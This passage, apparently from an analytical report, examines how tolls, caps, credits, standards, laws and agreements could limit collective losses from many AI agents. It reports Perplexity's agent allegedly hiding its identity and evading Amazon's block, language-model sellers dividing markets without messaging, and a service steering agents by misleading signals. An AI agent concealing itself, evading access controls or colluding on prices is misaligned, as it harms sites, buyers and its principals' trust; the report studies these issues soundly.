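Whether travellers do better with tolls than with a ban can depend on who gets the money. If the operator keeps the tolls, time and tolls add up to 305 for the two bridge users in the group of 18 and 310 for everyone else. All of them would prefer a closed bridge, where the total is 300 each. If the operator instead shares the tolls equally among the 18, the totals fall to about 293 and 298, and everyone does better than under a ban. This assumes that travellers ignore the small part of their own toll that comes back to them. With ten travellers, everyone should cross, but each has a total of 305 if the operator keeps the tolls, compared with 260 if the bridge is closed.

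### When tolls beat closures

*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) studies tolls that are not refunded, so they count as a cost to travellers alongside travel time. In any network with one origin, one destination and a very large number of travellers, if travel times rise linearly with traffic, the best tolls never do better than the best set of road closures.

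The standard toll, which charges each traveller for the delay they cause others, does not reduce travellers' total cost in these networks. In the version of Braess's network where the free link raises everyone's time from 1.5 to 2, that toll is half a unit on each narrow road. Traffic then splits evenly and each trip takes 1.5, but everyone also pays 0.5, so the total is still 2. A toll of half a unit on the free link alone works better. Nobody uses the link or pays the toll, and each trip takes 1.5, the same as if the link were closed.

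If travel times can rise nonlinearly, as they do on a busy server, tolls can do far better in some networks than any set of closures. But across all networks, the largest possible gain from tolls is no greater than the largest possible gain from closures, although the two may occur in different networks. When travel times are linear, finding good tolls is as hard as finding good closures.

Cole and colleagues point out that a "tax" can also be something nobody can refund, such as a delay. For example, some websites make browsers solve puzzles, which uses computing time that visitors can't get back. An operator has more reason to set a price if it can collect money and return it to users, and more reason to consider a plain block if the only tax it can impose is wasted effort.

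### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

The toll of 105 works because the operator knows exactly how traffic slows the narrow stretches. Operators usually know less. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in 1974. As *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022) describes it, producers have full information, but the regulator must choose between controlling a price and controlling a quantity with incomplete information about costs and benefits. The regulator can't be sure what quantity a fixed price will produce or how much a fixed quantity will be worth to users, so the better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

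Suppose many agents query a shared database. In an average minute, the first query is worth 100 to its user, and each further query is worth 1 less than the one before. In a busy minute the first is worth 120, and in a quiet minute 80. The operator must set its rule before knowing which kind of minute it will be.

First suppose that each query delays other users by an amount worth 40, no matter how many queries there are. A price of 40 per query is then always right. At that price, agents send 80 queries in a busy minute and 40 in a quiet one, and each query is worth at least the delay it causes. A cap of 60 queries per minute is right only in an average minute. It blocks 20 worthwhile queries in a busy minute and lets through 20 that do more harm than good in a quiet one. Either way, the loss is about 200.

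Now suppose that queries cause no delays up to 60 a minute, but any more crash the database. With a price of 40, agents send 80 queries in the first busy minute and crash it. A cap of 60 queries a minute prevents this.

Between these extremes, let v be the amount by which the value of a query falls with each one sent, and h the amount by which the harm from a query rises. If both change at a steady rate, the average advantage of a price over a cap is

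σ²(v − h) / 2v²,

where σ² is the variance in what queries are worth. In the first case, σ² is 400, v is 1 and h is 0, which gives 200. The price is better when v is larger than h, and the cap is better when h is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which is better. A cap therefore suits resources that fail suddenly, and a price suits those that slow down gradually.

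An operator could also issue a fixed number of permits and let users trade them, which should move them to those who need them most. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that quotas that can't be traded can be more efficient when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. For example, suppose two databases can each handle 60 queries a minute, and the operator issues 120 permits for one query a minute each. Trading might move 100 of the permits to one database and crash it.

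### Credits that users cannot buy

A price in money favours richer people. San Mateo County in California has tried to soften this by giving low-income residents a $100 credit towards tolls on a highway's express lanes. Jalota, Lazarus and colleagues modelled this scheme in *Credit-Based Congestion Pricing* (2022) and found that credits could give low-income drivers faster trips with comparatively little effect on other drivers' costs.

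In *CARMA*, Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing money with credits that commuters cannot buy or sell. Commuters bid these credits for places in a fast lane that never has a queue. At the end of each day, the system shares out the spent credits equally. A commuter who stays in the slow lane on an easy day therefore has more to bid on an urgent one.

In a numerical model with 9,000 commuters, each of whom was in a hurry one day in five, the credits cut the average queuing time by 20% and the average cost of travel by 30%. The best possible toll on the fast lane achieved almost the same reductions. The two schemes gave different results when a fifth of the commuters were rich enough to value their time at six times the usual rate every day. Under the toll, these rich commuters filled the fast lane, while everyone else queued for 37 minutes on average and was no better off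 than with no scheme. Under the credits, both groups had the same wait and both gained.

These results assume that commuters bid in their best long-term interests, and Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that bidding is hard to implement and less intuitive than a toll. That is less of an obstacle for AI agents, which could bid every few seconds without bothering anyone. A bigger obstacle is that a principal can gain by opening extra accounts, as with per-user rate limits. Agents that rarely need the resource can also accumulate credits. In one test, commuters who travelled at a quiet hour would have ended up with all the credits if the researchers had not capped each balance at three times the average.

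### Steering agents with recommendations

Agents can ignore a recommendation without penalty. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* tested whether a central service could steer 100 to 900 Q-learning agents away from the harmful link in Braess's network. The service sent every agent a signal before each trip, and each agent learned for itself which route worked best after each signal.

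With 93 different signals, the service brought the agents very close to the best possible average. With only three, the result was about the same as with no signals, and random signals made it worse. The service also had access to every agent's current estimates of the routes, which is an unrealistic advantage.

This method relies on misleading the agents. The link is the better choice for each agent, so the service has to choose signals that leave agents believing it is slower than it is. The paper describes this as tricking them and warns that others could use the technique for worse ends. A principal who discovered it would have good reason to switch the signals off. Honest advice is more promising for correlated-choice losses, where an agent can gain by following good advice. The plain tip in the two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues worked this way.

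### When fewer choices help the user

Some limits on choice help the user directly, as shorter lists of search results did in the simulated restaurant market. Platforms that match people with jobs or partners have a further reason to limit choice, because when everyone has more options, each person also faces more competition.

Suppose 100 equally qualified people want 50 equally good jobs. Employers hire one after another, each choosing at random among the applicants still available. If everyone applies for every job, each person writes 50 applications and has a 50% chance of being hired. If the platform caps everyone at ten applications, spread at random, each job still attracts about 20 people, so all the jobs are filled and the chance is still 50%. Each person writes 40 fewer applications, and each employer reads about 20 instead of 100.

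Without the cap, anyone who sends only a few applications risks losing out to people who send more. If the other 99 people send ten applications each, someone who sends 50 has a better than 95% chance of a job. Everyone therefore applies everywhere, and the advantage disappears. A dating site can help in a similar way by showing each member ten people instead of a thousand, because each member then competes with fewer others for each person's attention.

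AI agents change who benefits from such a cap. When an agent can write an application in seconds, the applicant saves little time by sending fewer, and most of the gain goes to employers who can read only 20 applications properly. Applicants then benefit mainly from having their applications read more carefully. The cap also does more harm when jobs differ. Someone who knows which ten jobs suit them loses little, but a person changing careers may use all ten applications on the wrong jobs.

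## Who sets the restrictions

A job site can cap applications because every application passes through it. Nobody has that kind of control over AI agents in general, so restrictions have to come from several kinds of rule-setter, which differ in what they can control and whose interests they have reason to serve.

| Rule-setter | Actions it can remove | Agents it cannot reach | Whose welfare it has reason to serve |
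|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anything its own models and products do | Rivals' agents, and open models that others have retrained | Its paying customers |
| Platform owner | Anything on its own service | Agents elsewhere, and agents it cannot tell from people | Itself, and users it might lose |
| Standards body | None directly, but it defines identities and signals that others can enforce | Agents whose developers ignore the standard | The members who write the standard |
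| Government | Anything it can define, detect and punish | Agents abroad, and harms that no law describes | Voters, including those who use no agent |
| Principals acting together | Anything their own agents do | The agents of anyone who stays out | Themselves |

### Developers

A developer can train its model to refuse an action, give the agent no tool for it, or forbid it in the usage policy that customers accept. A trained refusal applies wherever the model is used, unless the developer releases the model's weights and somebody retrains it. A usage policy relies on penalties, since the developer can close a customer's account only after noticing a violation.

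Developers have mostly used these powers to prevent harm that one agent can do alone. For example, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to ask permission before buying anything. This protects a user from an unwanted order, but it doesn't stop ten thousand users from each approving an order for the same 500 concert tickets.

A developer is well placed to help prevent collective losses, because it can see what all its agents are doing and could spread them across different times or sellers. But its income comes from its own customers, and a restriction that its rivals do not adopt can make its product look worse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and Meta declined.

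Training agents to cooperate also raises the question of whose gains should count for more. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models principals who each delegate to an agent. If the agents are fully capable, cooperate perfectly and share their own principals' preferences, they reach an outcome where no principal can do better without another doing worse. More than one outcome can meet this condition. On the bridge network, closing the bridge and splitting the travellers evenly meets it, and so does sending the same two travellers across every day. The proof guarantees the highest total for the principals only if the agents' payoffs also have the same relative scales as their principals'. Developers would therefore have to decide how much a minute of one customer's time counts relative to a minute of another's.

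### Amazon and the shopping agents

A platform owner can restrict every agent on its service, whoever built it, if it can recognise the agents. Amazon has found this difficult.

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. A user can ask Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity chose not to reveal the agent in its user-agent string, a line of text that software can use to identify itself to a website.

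Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's agents in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) then accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently.

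Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order and then overturned it on August 4.

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, reasoned that the federal law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and that the customer was the person accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the customer's computer and never directly with Amazon's. Amazon's reading of the law could also have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping. The narrow ruling leaves open other kinds of claim and cases where a developer controls its agent more closely. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access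 through its terms of service.

On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, with a pop-up telling customers that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they agreed to. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also accuses it of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed Amazon among the retailers that block shopping agents, while some others accept them.

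Perplexity has therefore defeated Amazon's attempt to ban its agent as a form of hacking, but it has not won a right to access the store. Amazon can still try to block the agent technically, and it can act against customers who break its terms. Both methods work only if Amazon can detect the agent.

Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and collects account data. It also says agents skip the personalised parts of its pages and so show people unsuitable products. Meta says Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and cannot see them. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit found that Amazon had weak evidence of harm to its reputation and security.

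These complaints are about privacy, security and the quality of shopping, not about agents getting in one another's way. The dispute is therefore a test of who has the power to restrict agents, but it is not evidence that this restriction prevents a collective loss.

### Standards for identifying agents

Amazon objects to both Comet and Muse partly because they do not identify themselves. A reliable way to identify agents would also help websites enforce rate limits, because they could count requests by the person or organization an agent acts for instead of by internet address.

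The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022. Amazon has used its robots.txt file to tell two OpenAI bots to stay out, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. However, the file cannot check who a visitor is.

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to give bots an identity that others cannot fake. A bot's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. A program that used a well-known crawler's name without its secret key would fail the check.

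A signature of this kind identifies the operator but does not show how many people its agents are acting for, so a shop that wants to sell one ticket per person also needs a credential linked to each of those people. The signature cannot reveal agents that do not sign their requests. An agent in a customer's own browser can look like the customer, so a shop could be sure of excluding unsigned agents only by demanding proof from everyone, including people who shop for themselves.

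The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Around the same time, NIST asked for comments on agent security and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their permissions.

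The initiative's stated goals are that people can trust agents, that agents act securely for their users, and that agents work across different systems. An agent could meet all three goals and still join 17 others on the bridge. Better identification would make quotas easier to enforce, but somebody else would have to set them. NIST's standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

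### Laws that prohibit an action

A government can impose a restriction on developers and platforms that would never agree to it. Several US states have recently prohibited certain ways of using software to set prices. The best-known target is RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, alleging that competing landlords had supplied private data that helped them all charge more.

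New York's law on rent-setting software took effect in December 2025. It covers software that collects information such as rents and occupancy from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends what to charge. Landlords break the law if they knowingly or recklessly set rents based on its recommendations. They can still use software that works only from their own records.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

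These laws protect buyers by removing an option that sellers would like to keep, whereas the output cap raised both Cournot sellers' profits at their buyers' expense. Sellers therefore have an incentive to look for a way around the laws, and separate agents may provide one. The language-model firms in *Institutional AI* often divided a market without messaging each other. If two real sellers' agents did the same using only public prices, New York's ban on pooling landlords' data would not apply. In California, a court would still need to find a conspiracy or coercion.

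A law can also back up a platform's own limit. The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get round the controls a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits. In its first cases under the act, in 2021, the Federal Trade Commission accused three New York brokers of buying more than 150,000 tickets with automated software and hundreds of fictitious accounts. The brokers agreed to penalties of about $31 million, most of which the commission suspended because they could not pay. These cases came more than four years after Congress passed the act, a long time in a market where agents' behaviour can change within months.

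### Agreements that leave no principal worse off

Principals might not need an outside authority if they could jointly change their agents' instructions. Each would want a guarantee that the change wouldn't leave them worse off, even if they didn't know how the agents would have behaved without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies when such a guarantee is possible.

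A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the agents would have played under their original instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes the general idea as a change to everyone's strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were.

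Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is the demand game, which can be pictured as a dispute between two countries' agents over a piece of land. Each agent can demand the land or yield, and can come armed or unarmed. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| First agent | Second: armed, demands | Second: armed, yields | Second: unarmed, demands | Second: unarmed, yields |
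|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed, yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed, yields | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Coming armed and yielding is better for an agent than either unarmed option, whatever the other agent does, so both come armed. The theory makes no firm prediction about what they do next. One may demand while the other yields, both may yield, or both may demand and lose 5 each.

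Banning weapons is not a safe remedy. When both agents are unarmed, each always gets more by demanding than by yielding, so both demand and each country gets 1. A country whose agent would have demanded successfully while armed loses 1 by agreeing to the ban.

The solution is to ban weapons and also change what the agents aim for. The countries tell both agents to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if each side lost 5. The agents now face the same payoffs as in the original armed contest, and if they play the same way, each original outcome has an unarmed counterpart.

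| What the agents do | Payoffs if armed | Payoffs if unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agreement leaves no country worse off in any row, and each gains 6 when both agents demand. In the equilibrium where the agents randomise, each demands one time in six, so they clash once in 36 contests. The agreement then raises each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1. It changes nothing if one agent would always have yielded.

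The result depends on several assumptions, including that agents never choose an option if another would be better whatever happens, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. Language-model agents may well violate the second assumption, since bridge use in the experiment by Goodyear and colleagues depended heavily on how the prompt presented past rounds.

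The agents must also act on the false payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes that in Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, these payoffs are typically unrelated to the principals' preferences. An agent that realized the clash was harmless would demand every time, and the guarantee would fail.

Finally, both countries must be bound by the agreement and able to check that the other has kept it. A country that secretly sent an armed agent to meet an unarmed one would get 5 and leave the other with −5. The program-games paper uses a method called renegotiation, in which the principals submit computer programs to play for them. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If that would waste value, they move to an outcome that is better for both, but only if both contain the renegotiation step. This method works better for short programs that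 can inspect each other than for language models, whose behaviour is hard to verify from their internal numbers.

By the same test, closing the bridge in the 18-traveller network is not quite safe. If 16 agents then crowded onto one route, each would pay 370, more than the 360 each pays when everyone crosses the bridge. An agreement that closes the bridge and assigns nine agents to each route is safe.

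A mediator could assign actions to agents. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each player either acts alone or lets a mediator choose its action. The mediator maximises the total payoff of the players who delegate, while ensuring that none of them gets less than if nobody had delegated. With two players, delegating never leaves a player worse off than acting alone.

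That guarantee does not hold for the 18 travellers. If one refuses to delegate and crosses the bridge, the mediator minimises the total cost of only the other 17, which it does by sending three of them across as well. The traveller who refused incurs a cost of 220, well below the average if everyone had delegated. Everyone can see that they could gain by refusing, so this agreement also needs a way to keep people in.

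### Preventing congestion or protecting a position

If rival companies agree to restrict their agents, a competition authority may see the agreement as a cartel. US courts treat agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, without weighing their benefits. They judge most other joint rules by their effects. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that college football teams need some common rules to play at all, but struck down their joint limit on televised games.

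By analogy, agents' owners would probably find it easier to defend a shared rule about the order in which agents reserve a room and a projector than a shared cap on how much their agents sell. Many useful restrictions fall between these two, such as a joint limit on how often shopping agents may query a store.

European Union law has a more explicit test. It can exempt a restrictive agreement that improves production or distribution, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. The output cap on the two Cournot sellers would fail because it gave buyers no share of the benefit. An agreement among delivery companies to keep their agents off a congested link might pass if customers got faster or cheaper deliveries.

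Standards bodies face a related danger, since their members may have products to protect. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a standards association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring when steel-pipe makers packed its annual meeting with new members, who voted the proposal down. The Supreme Court held that the steel-pipe makers could be liable under competition law. A group of large developers could do something similar by writing an identity standard that small rivals cannot afford to meet.

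A platform acting alone does not need an agreement, and a company may generally choose whom it deals with, though dominant companies have less freedom. People disagree about whether Amazon is protecting shoppers or itself. Amazon's case has some force, because it deals with the complaints when an agent orders the wrong product, and it has to recognise agents before it can limit them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says it applies the same principle to its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites. According to The Information, Amazon says retailers can opt out at any time.

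The case against Amazon starts with its advertising business, which earned $68 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that protecting this business may be one of Amazon's main reasons for blocking outside agents, since an agent that goes straight to a product gives its user little reason to look at sponsored listings. Amazon also sells its own AI agents. Perplexity argued in a November 2025 post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

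A platform can have both motives, so examining the rule is more useful than guessing at the motive. A rule aimed at congestion would normally limit what causes it, such as the number of requests, and would apply equally to the platform's own agents. Its benefits should also appear in figures covering buyers and sellers as well as the platform. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves fits this description fairly well. A block on every outside agent, including those that identify themselves and make few requests, would need a different justification.

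### Proposals for shared infrastructure

Several research groups have proposed systems that would let different rule-setters work together. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) recommend building tools and protocols outside the agents, much as the web relies on shared security protocols. Some of these tools and protocols would link an agent to a legally responsible person or certify how it behaves. Others would let people report incidents or undo an agent's actions.

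Two of the paper's proposals are directly relevant to collective losses. Separate channels for agents' traffic would let a website slow or stop agents without blocking people. Commitment devices would let agents make promises that others can rely on, such as the travellers' conditional promises to stay off the bridge.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It recommends testing agents in groups, since a model that behaves well alone may not do so among others. It also recommends developing ways for agents to make credible commitments, though these can prevent one kind of failure and cause another. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and two sellers' agents could commit to each other to keep prices high.

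In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider markets in which agents trade mostly with one another. They recommend designing these markets deliberately and controlling how easily money and shocks pass from them into the human economy. One of their proposals is to auction scarce resources and give each user's agent the same starting budget. These budgets resemble the fast-lane credits that commuters could not buy, and both depend on reliable identities.

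Identity requirements also draw the strongest objections from critics. A system that links every agent to a person could let websites track what that person reads and buys, and whoever keeps the list of approved agents gains power over all of them. When Cloudflare introduced a programme for recognising signed agents in 2025, the essay *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers* accepted that agents need a way to prove who they are, but objected to a single company running the register and called for open protocols instead.

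Open protocols would reduce dependence on one company, but each website would still decide which verified agents to admit, so a small developer with a valid signature could be shut out of most large sites. Privacy is easier to protect, at least in principle. A trusted issuer could give each person one anonymous credential per website, which would let a ticket seller limit each person to one ticket without learning their name. Someone would still have to run the issuer and decide who qualifies for a credential.
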